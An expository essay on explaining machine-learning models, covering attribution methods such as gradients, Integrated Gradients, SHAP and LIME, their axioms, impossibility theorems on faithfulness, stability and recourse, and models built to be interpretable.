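# Whether explanations of AI models must trade one virtue against another, and whether models can be built to be interpretable

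## What an explanation of a model is, and what is asked of it

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. The people who train the model choose the function's general form and collect the examples. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the examples about as well as they can. Anyone can read a model with five parameters, but a large neural network has billions, and nobody can tell from looking at them why one applicant scored 0.3 and another 0.7. An explanation describes how the model gets from input to output in terms a person can understand.

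A model may need explaining even when it is usually right. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. When they looked at which words drove its predictions, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, and the held-out posts came from the same source and shared that quirk, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. They also mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome to be predicted. This flaw is hard to spot in the raw data but obvious when "patient ID" appears in an explanation.

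There are two ways to get an explanation of a model. One is to train the model without regard to explaining it, then run a second procedure on it to produce a post-hoc explanation. The other is to constrain the model's structure or training so that a stated kind of explanation is part of its computation. Such a model is interpretable by design, and a list of five if-then rules is a clear example. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for the post-hoc approach in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They say that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a deep network is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so users need a simpler model that approximates it.

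*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite case, objecting that post-hoc tools explain a model that nobody trained to be explained. A probe, for example, can show that information is recoverable from a network's internal state, but not that the network uses it. The researchers' own language model computes its output as a sum of contributions from named concepts and a residual for whatever the concepts miss. Their objection is fair, though they work at Guide Labs, a company that builds inherently interpretable models. But in such a model, a variable labeled with one concept may also carry other information that the model uses. This is called concept leakage, and it makes the label misleading.

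### Four ways to compute an attribution

Much of the argument about post-hoc explanation concerns one form, the attribution, which is a list of numbers representing each input feature's contribution to the model's output. We write f for the model and x for the input, with features x₁ to x_d.

The **gradient** is the oldest and simplest of the four. The number for feature i is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, which is how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model this slope is the feature's coefficient, and practitioners often multiply it by the feature's value.

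**Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline: a reference input x′ against which to measure contributions. For images it might be an all-black picture. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, takes the gradient at each point on the way, averages, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

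IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Now let the features arrive one at a time, in some order, and note how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

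φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over every set S that lacks i

Suppose a model has two features, and v is 0 with neither of them, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and whichever comes second adds 2, so each gets 1.5 when averaged over both orders. Defining v is hard because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the known features, then approximate it by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the definition and the approximation give different numbers when features are correlated. The exact calculation also needs v for all 2^d sets of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software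 uses sampling instead.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small model g to the behaviour of f near the input. For a text it runs like this. Delete words at random to make several thousand damaged copies. Run f on every copy. Give each copy a weight πₓ that shrinks with its distance from the original. Pick at most K words, and find the linear weights on those words that best reproduce f's outputs on the weighted copies. Those weights are the attribution. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

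L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted error and Ω a penalty on complexity, here infinite for more than K words. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this; *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME is also closer to SHAP than it looks. Lundberg and Lee proved that with one particular choice of weights, and no complexity penalty, the same regression returns the Shapley values.

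### What people want from an explanation

People mostly want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with how the model behaves. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, collects the formulas that researchers use to measure faithfulness. One family measures the error when the model's outputs are predicted from the explanation. Another measures whether the output stays about the same when the features that the explanation ranks highest are kept and the others are reset to a baseline. An explanation method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

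People also want an explanation to be stable, in two senses. Input stability means that the explanation changes little when the input changes little. Retraining stability means that it changes little when the same model is trained again with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that retraining a credit model with a different seed can make income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places at the top of the list of important inputs. This can happen because different models can predict about equally well on the same data while working differently. The set of such models is called the Rashomon set. An explanation can have input stability and still change on retraining, because input stability concerns a single model.

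Stability alone is not worth much. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is a constant one, which gives the same numbers for every input and is useless.

An explanation must also be short enough for its reader. A linear model with thousands of non-zero weights is transparent in principle, but no loan applicant will read them all, which is why LIME limits an explanation to K features. Chen and colleagues contrast the applicant, who needs to know a few things to change, with someone vetting a medical risk score, who may want an account of the entire model and be willing to spend time on it.

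Sundararajan and colleagues came at the matter from another side. They had found that every experimental test they could think of mixed up three possible culprits: odd inputs that the test itself had created, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. So they wrote down axioms, properties that a method either has or lacks whatever the data:

- Sensitivity axiom (their "Sensitivity(a)"): if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
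- Sensitivity(b), which others call "dummy": a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their builders wired them.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
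- Symmetry preservation: two features that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

Implementation invariance applies only to models that compute the same function. Two training runs nearly always produce different functions, so the axiom does not guarantee that explanations will stay stable after retraining.

### Two overworked words

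"Sensitivity" appears in the list above as something a method ought to have. For Yeh and colleagues it is something to keep low. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation that any change of size r or less in the input can bring about:

max ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

That is a measure of input instability. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use "sensitivity" as medical statisticians do, to mean a true-positive rate. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and must decide whether the model has some behaviour, such as responding to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the probability that the user detects the behaviour when it is present, calculated for the least favourable model. They note the conflicting uses of the word in a footnote.

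"Completeness" is a worse term, because each of its meanings is something one would want. The completeness axiom requires the attributions to add up to the output. This property is also called "efficiency" in game theory, "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee, and "summation-to-delta" in some other work. Caraker and colleagues instead call an explanation complete if it ranks every feature above or below every other, with no ties. "Full ranking" is a clearer name for that. An explanation can meet the first definition without meeting the second. In the earlier two-feature example, the attributions 1.5 and 1.5 add up to the output, but they are tied and so don't rank the features.

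A complete explanation, in the ordinary sense, leaves nothing out. We can measure this as coverage, the share of a prediction that an explanation's named parts account for. Coverage is also separate from whether the parts sum to the prediction. In the language model of Madsen and colleagues, the concepts and an unnamed residual sum exactly to the output score for each word, and they would still do so if the residual supplied nearly all of the score. We therefore can't draw conclusions about rankings or coverage from a proof about sums without further steps.

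### One function, two correct answers

Sundararajan and colleagues show how the gradient breaks the sensitivity axiom with a network of a single variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. So f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Only x has changed, so x must get a non-zero attribution. But the gradient at 2 is 0, because the function is flat there.

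Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 1. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1. Completeness requires this value, since f(2) − f(0) = 1. Sarpong and Commey still list raw gradients as a method that satisfies the sensitivity axiom, although raw gradients violate it in this example.

The gradient of 0 is still correct, because the output doesn't change when x moves from 2 to 2.1 or to 1.5. The gradient shows whether a small change in x would alter the output, while Integrated Gradients shows what difference it made that x was 2 and not 0. Someone who uses either number to answer the other question will get a misleading answer.

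Yeh and colleagues turned this into a theorem of sorts. They define the infidelity of an attribution φ as

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a change to the input, possibly random, and the user decides which changes matter. The term I·φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the rest is the change that happens. If I is always the full step from the baseline to the input, the best φ, once multiplied by that step, satisfies completeness. If I is a tiny step in one feature at a time, the best φ approaches the gradient. Both methods are as faithful as possible, to different changes. To call an explanation faithful without naming the change is to leave the claim unfinished.

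The same function also shows the difference between two senses of "sensitivity". When x drops from 1.05 to 0.95, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while Integrated Gradients, with the baseline still at 0, falls only from 1 to 0.95. The gradient is therefore not sensitive enough to satisfy the axiom at x = 2, but it is far too sensitive around x = 1 by the measure of Yeh and colleagues.

### Axioms that do go together

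Some desirable properties are compatible. Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing v among the players has these four properties: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the rule is linear in v. Sarpong and Commey sketch why. In a game that pays 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise, players outside T add nothing and get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable and their shares must sum to 1, so each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every v (with v = 0 when nobody is present) is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes all the shares. The two-feature example is the sum of the games for {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, so each feature gets 1 + ½ = 1.5, as before.

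Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties determine a unique attribution method: local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its attribution does not fall). These properties do not guarantee that interchangeable features get equal attributions (symmetry), although Lundberg and Lee said they did. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a counterexample that can be checked by hand. A method that always adds the features in the same order, and credits each with what it adds, satisfies all three properties but gives the two interchangeable features above 2 and 1. Van Batenburg proves uniqueness after restoring symmetry as a condition and restricting the conditions to features that are present.

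Integrated Gradients satisfies all of the 2017 axioms, so those are also compatible. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved the two properties incompatible. Bilodeau and colleagues proved how little a user can infer from methods that have both.

But even when axioms can all be satisfied together, they may not determine a single explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that if one allows averaging over several paths from baseline to input, Shapley's rule meets their axioms as well as Integrated Gradients does, and the two methods disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller throughout the path, while Shapley's rule gives each feature ½. They call the preference between the two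 methods somewhat subjective. The baseline matters just as much, since changing it can change the explanation without breaking any axiom. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey work out that Integrated Gradients yields (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

The axioms also omit much of what people originally wanted from an explanation, including brevity and stability under retraining. Which of these properties can one explanation have together, and under exactly what conditions? If a model is built to be interpretable from the start, do the conflicts go away, or do they reappear as other problems, such as lost accuracy or a residual that nobody can name?

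## Proofs about attributions that add up to the output

When an attribution method has completeness, its attributions sum to the model's output, but each one is not a reliable guide to how the model uses that feature. A contribution of +0.2 from income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would raise the score further, and a contribution of zero from a watermark in the corner of a photograph doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. With SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that combines completeness with a mild form of linearity, a user who knows nothing else about the model may do no better than random guessing at such inferences.

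### Two models with one attribution

The idea of the proof fits into a model with a single feature, z. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and take two models:

A(z) = z/2

B(z) = z up to z = 1.5, and 3 − z after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for both. But around z = 2, model A has a slope of ½ and model B has a slope of −1. If z is an applicant's income and the output is the chance of approval, a small pay rise helps under A and hurts under B. Every complete method gives the same attribution for both models, so the applicant can't use one to find out which model the bank is using.

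The function 1 − ReLU(1 − z) from the previous section also gets an attribution of 1, although it is flat at z = 2. The function |z − 1| outputs 1 at both z = 0 and z = 2, so it gets an attribution of 0, although its slope at 2 is 1. We can also change the attribution without changing how the model treats anyone with an income near 2. If A stays the same from z = 1 upwards but becomes 5 − 4.5z below that, its attribution drops from 1 to −4.

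Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features by assuming linearity, which they need only for additive models. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then linearity and the rule that unused features get zero together imply that feature j gets the same attribution in f as in fⱼ alone. So feature j gets 1 whether fⱼ is A or B, whatever the other functions are. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows, without linearity, that completeness and the zero-for-unused-features rule fix every attribution of a model that uses only one of its d features. That feature gets f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ), and the others get zero.

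SHAP uses a distribution of baselines where Integrated Gradients usually uses one, but this makes little difference. In a one-feature model, SHAP's attribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the baselines, and a bend in f between the baselines and the input can still give it any value.

### The general result

People use attributions to learn about a model, and Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The user picks a feature and a range around its current value, and has two hypotheses about what the model does in that range. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule, however complex, that turns the attribution alone into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

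Specificity is the probability that the test keeps a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity, here in the medical sense, the probability that it rejects a false one, each for the least favourable model. A perfect test scores 1 on each. A coin that rejects 30% of the time, without looking at anything, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and whatever the coin's bias the two add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, under two assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

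Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

so the best possible test is no better than some coin.

Models A and B show why. They have the same attribution, so any rule must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, q, for both. Model A is rising, so the rule is right about it with probability 1 − q. Model B is falling, so the rule is right about it with probability q. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − q and the sensitivity at most q. This pair is enough to give the bound, but the full proof constructs a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the input. Trusting only large attributions doesn't help, because for every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

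One of the theorem's assumptions is that there is room around the range the user is asking about and that the baseline lies outside that range. If the user asks about incomes between 1.7 and 2.3 and moves the baseline to 1.8, the attribution is 0.1 for A and −0.2 for B, and the signs are right. The theorem requires distance between the baseline and the input because the model's slope can change there, outside the range the user is asking about.

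The other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich in piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight pieces, like B. Neural networks with ReLUs easily satisfy this assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which don't satisfy it. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows the distance can calculate the slope.

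The theorem also covers only the usual version of SHAP, which treats the features as independent. It doesn't cover LIME or the raw gradient, because neither has completeness. The raw gradient would distinguish A from B, but it describes the model only at the input itself, so a user who asks about a range of incomes can't be sure that the slope keeps its sign across that range.

For both models, the attribution of 1 is still a correct answer to the question about the baseline, but both applications that Bilodeau and colleagues work out are about what happens near the input.

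In recourse, a person whom a model has turned down wants to know what to change. They need to know whether the output rises or falls in a feature they control, and they cannot tell this from the sign of an attribution, even if the method is complete and linear. Someone checking whether an image classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark, needs to know whether the output varies with that feature. They cannot tell this from an attribution near zero, as |z − 1| shows. People do make such inferences; for example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that read Shapley values as effects.

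### From the worst case to ordinary networks

A bank is unlikely to have trained model B on purpose, and a reader may fairly object that a theorem about the worst-case model applies only to unusual models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers, one mathematical and one experimental.

The mathematical answer replaces the worst case with an average. When the model is drawn at random from a class of polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's local direction at least a quarter of the time. This result is weaker than the main theorem. An attribution that was wrong a quarter of the time would still carry some information, since a coin flip is wrong half the time, but the actual error rate could be higher. The rate must also depend on how the polynomials are drawn. For quadratics az + bz², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero,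 a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. Because the curvature is mild, these have opposite signs only about 10% of the time.

The experimental answer is more persuasive, because it concerns networks that nobody designed to cause problems. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks to high accuracy on eight data sets, including wine-quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained each network ten times and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients values for 20 examples. They then checked how the network's output actually changed around each example. For recourse, they checked whether the output increased or decreased with the feature, and for spurious features, whether it stayed flat or varied. A user needs a cut-off to draw a conclusion from an attribution, and they tried 40.

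Each cut-off gives a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate, which can be plotted as a point. If the attributions carried information about local behaviour, the points would curve away from the line that random guessing produces, but they stayed near it. The tests' accuracy sometimes exceeded 50% because the cases were unbalanced, but the attributions did no better than always guessing the more common answer. If a network is rising in 80 cases out of 100, for example, a user who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time without any explanation.

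So the worst case is apparently not rare, at least for this question and this kind of network. Twenty examples per setting is a modest sample, and a method with a distant baseline is poorly suited to this question. The experiments do not show that SHAP values are random numbers, or that they fail to account for the gap between an applicant and the average applicant. But they do give reason to doubt that training alone produces networks so well-behaved that the distinction doesn't matter.

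The proof needs only one fixed model that the user can't see inside. Unlike the impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues, it involves no retraining or correlated features.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on nearby inputs to see what it does there, and they prove that this works. Two runs are enough for A and B. At z = 1.9 and z = 2.1, model A outputs 0.95 and 1.05, and model B outputs 1.1 and 0.9.

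Their guarantee for the spurious-feature question depends on how steep the model can be. Let L be an upper limit on its slope, δ the distance that the feature may move either way, and ε the smallest variation that the user cares about. Run the model n times with the feature set to random values in the range, and report the feature as used if any output differs. An unused feature never changes the output, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

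1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one random value misses the variation. It can't be too close to 1, because a change of size ε can't fit in a very thin spike when the model's slope is limited. For example, 44 runs bring the sensitivity above 99% if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1. No complete and linear attribution has such a guarantee.

Answering questions about many features at once takes many runs of the model. A region that covers half the range of each feature covers a quarter of the area when there are two features and about a thousandth of the volume when there are ten. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs at about 20,000 for ten features. That number grows exponentially with the number of features, and they prove a lower bound nearly as high, so better programming won't prevent the growth. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the general question would take too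 many runs to answer, and the user has to narrow it.

Still, 20,000 runs is less excessive than it sounds, because an exact SHAP computation for ten features takes about as many. It needs the value of 1,024 sets of features, and each value is an average over baseline rows, so 20 rows require 20,480 runs. The same number of runs could have been used to answer a definite question.

The guarantee depends on L, which few people know for a large network. A more serious problem is that direct querying requires access to the model. A bank or an auditor can run the model as often as they like, but a rejected applicant usually gets one letter. Direct querying is therefore a good argument against auditors relying on attributions, but a much weaker one against people relying on them when they have nothing else. It does suggest what those people should ask for, such as whether they would have been approved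 with 10% more income, which takes one run of the model to answer.

### Too few numbers

An attribution method can be both complete and linear, but an earlier proof shows that two desirable properties conflict. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, studied saliency maps, which are attributions for images, with one number per pixel. They proved that a map can't both account for the output numerically and reflect how strongly the output reacts to each pixel.

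They start from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, where w is a list of D slopes, one per feature, and b is a constant. They use "weak dependence" for the requirement that a map stay the same throughout a region and depend only on that region's w and b. The gradient meets this requirement because it equals w within a region.

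Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more broadly than attributions summing to the output difference. They require only that some fixed function recover f(x) from the map and the input, or f(x) − f(x′) if the baseline and its map are also given. "Recoverability" is a better name for this property. Summing the entries is one such function, and requiring it conflicts directly with weak dependence. As x moves within a region, the output changes, so the sum must change, and the map can't stay constant. They show that allowing any other function doesn't remove the conflict.

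The proof compares the number of values that describe the model with the number a map can hold. Inside a region, the model has D slopes and a constant, but a map has only D entries. Under weak dependence, two models with different slopes or a different constant must therefore sometimes share a map. If a recipe could recover the output from that map at every point of the region, the two models would agree at every point. Because they are linear there, they would then have the same slopes and the same constant, which is a contradiction. The counting step requires the map to vary continuously with the model's parameters. Otherwise, one could store two numbers in a single entry by interleaving their digits, though nobody could read such a map.

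Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions. If the network has no constant terms, D numbers are enough. If the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece, the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The second exception is close to the one that Bilodeau and colleagues need, which is that the model has no bend between the baseline and the input.

They illustrate the conflict with a function of two features. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

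| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

The model reacts three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs. Yet x₂ gets the larger attribution at the first input, the two tie at the second, and x₁ gets the larger one at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call these attributions counter-intuitive. That criticism is only partly fair, because the attributions correctly measure each feature's contribution along the path from (0, 0), and the early part of that path runs through the region where x₂ dominates. But the example does show that the order of the features in a complete attribution can reverse while the model's local behaviour stays the same.

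Their way out is to stop asking D numbers to do the work of D + 1. For a ReLU network without constants, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x exactly. With constants, which engineers call biases, the equation needs another term:

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

Here b is the list of all the biases in the network, and ∇_b f is the slope of the output with respect to each of them. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradients and the bias terms together the "full-gradients". These are constant within a region and, together with the input, determine the output, so both properties hold. The method uses no baseline. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it attributes the whole output of 1 to the outer constant, whereas Integrated Gradients attributes it to x.

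The explanation is now long, because it has an entry for every bias in the network, and a typical image classifier has thousands of them. Someone who asks why a photograph was labelled "bicycle" does not want a table of neurons. Some biases are not explicit parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret count as implicit biases the running averages that many networks use to rescale their internal signals, and found that these were often much larger than the explicit ones.

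So Srinivas and Fleuret compress the table back into a picture, which they call FullGrad. For each layer of the network, they take the size of the bias terms at each position, ignoring signs, stretch the result to the size of the image and add everything up. In two tests on image classifiers, FullGrad picked out important and unimportant pixels better than the methods they compared it with. But FullGrad is a saliency map, so the theorem applies to it too, as they acknowledge. They also found that no single way of compressing the table was best for every task. Ignoring signs helped on the main tests but hurt when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, because that depends on whether a pixel is evidence for or against the 8. They advise choosing the compression to suit the use and telling domain experts in advance which property has been given up.

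### When attributions do carry information

Work since 2024 has mostly accepted these results and asked what a user would have to know, or add, to get around them.

One answer is that the model must be nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that for smooth models, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the zero-for-unused-features rule gives approximately the gradient times the distance from the baseline. If inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the method responds in a controlled way to small changes in the model, the error is at most L·d·M/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of features, and L measures how strongly the attribution reacts to a change in the model. When M = 0, the attribution gives the slope exactly. The bound is less helpful for ReLU networks, because their kinks must first be smoothed, and M grows as the smoothed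 network gets closer to the original. The bound is useless for a model such as B, and not much good for an image with 150,000 pixels as features.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive and propose dropping it while keeping linearity. They assign attributions to the simplest functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and add these up to get the attributions for any other model. In their first worked case, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held at its value and the others vary. This does not help the applicant in the two-model example, because A and B both output 1 at z = 2, so z gets the same attribution in both. It also gives a feature that the model never uses an attribution equal to the model's average output, which is hardly ever zero. Dropping completeness therefore does not by itself provide information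 about what happens near the input.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use learning theory to define when an explanation is informative. The user begins with a set of models they consider possible. Learning the prediction rules out models with a different output at that input, and learning the explanation rules out more. The explanation is informative if ruling out these additional models leaves a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well the set can fit random labels. In the two-model example, someone who knows that the output at 2 is 1 and the attribution is 1 can deduce that the output at 0 is 0. This fixes the model's output at one more point, but a class flexible enough to pass through any points remains almost as flexible.

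By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. This matters because the earlier theorem was about piecewise linear models, and a tree's output changes in steps. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. But many tabular models in use are sums of hundreds of shallow trees, and such a sum is equivalent to one much deeper tree, so the guarantee does not obviously apply to them. Gradients are likewise uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if slopes and curvature are known to be low. The alternative to restricting the model is to enrich the explanation, for instance by certifying that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

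Günther and colleagues write that current local post-hoc explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the local stability of the explanation. Their definition does not fully support this claim, because an explanation can answer one question well without making the set of possible models any simpler. For example, a gradient is uninformative in their sense about the class of all differentiable functions, but it still gives the slope at the input, which may be what someone wanted to know. Their practical advice still holds, since a SHAP value is much more useful with a guarantee about the model than without one.

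A more hopeful result comes from combining many attributions. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a data set and discard the features with small averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether this is sound. It is sound for a model with one feature, because only a constant function has an attribution of 0 everywhere. The function |z − 1|, for example, has an attribution of 0 at z = 2 but −1 at z = 1. With more features, the method can fail. They construct data that lie on a ring in two dimensions and a function that depends on both features on the ring, although the SHAP values of one feature are zero at every point of it. This is possible because SHAP mixes the coordinates of different data points and so runs the model at points off the ring, where they chose the function's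 values to cancel the dependence.

A simple fix is to let each feature range over its observed values independently of the others, which turns the ring into the square around it, and to compute SHAP values there. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data table separately before computing the values. One can prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this larger set if and only if the model does not use the feature on it. One can also prove that if a feature's SHAP values on this set are small on average, removing the feature has a small effect, and that this holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, however badly it approximates the true Shapley values. The earlier negative result therefore applies only to one attribution at one input. Complete and linear attributions can show whether a model uses a feature anywhere, provided that one computes enough of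 them in the right places.

An attribution can describe a model's behaviour perfectly and still be a poor guide to the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a signal, x₁ is the signal plus some noise, and x₂ is a separate recording of the same noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 1, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, and the attributions from a baseline of zero are 4 and −1, which add up to the model's output of 3. The model is linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply, and the attribution to x₂ correctly shows that the model subtracts it. But if the outcome were a disease, a doctor would be wrong to conclude from that attribution that x₂ is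 associated with the disease.

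## Proofs about stability

An attribution can correctly describe one model at one input and still be hard to use because it is unstable. Two nearly identical loan applicants may get very different explanations, and the same applicant may get a new explanation after the bank retrains its model. Researchers have proved that both kinds of instability can occur even with a good attribution method. For some models, any method that gives every applicant useful advice must change that advice abruptly between some nearly identical applicants. If two equally good models rely on different features, no single ranking of the features can describe both correctly.

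### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want a model to decide differently about them and can change their own features to some extent. In their running example, a program accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The example came from van Erven's attempts to get a transport card from the Dutch railways, when he couldn't work out why his photograph was rejected.

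Let z be the person's average brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the program accepts a photograph when z is at most −1 or at least 1. The decision boundary consists of the points −1 and 1, and the program rejects every photograph between them. Suppose the user can change z by up to 1.5. If z is 0.8, they must raise it to get the photograph accepted, because lowering it by 1.5 only brings it to −0.7. If z is −0.8, they must lower it. If z is between −0.5 and 0.5, either direction works.

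Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would work whenever the user can make one. In symbols, the attribution at x must satisfy

φ(x) = α(y − x)

for some α > 0 and some y that the user can reach and that gives them what they want. This asks very little. Any workable direction will do, the length of the attribution doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything if no reachable change would help. They call a method robust if its attributions are continuous, so that they never jump as the input changes. This is a mild form of input stability, since a continuous attribution may still change quickly.

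In the photograph example, no method can have both properties. The attribution must be negative at z = −0.8 and positive at z = 0.8, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. It can't be zero where only one direction works, because there it has to point in that direction. So it must be zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, where either direction would work but the attribution gives the user neither.

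The general theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, provided the goal is sometimes reachable and not already met. If the set of possible inputs is large enough, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The proof uses a model much like the photograph checker, flat in the middle with a different value on either side. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also covers LIME, the raw gradient and counterfactual explanations, which show the user a nearby input that would have got a different decision.

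Even a model as simple as f(x) = x² has the conflict when the user wants a higher output, so the proof that such a model exists doesn't depend on an unusual example. Fokkema and colleagues expect to find the conflict in most non-trivial models, including linear models with one squared feature added, decision trees and neural networks. They don't measure how many real applicants it affects.

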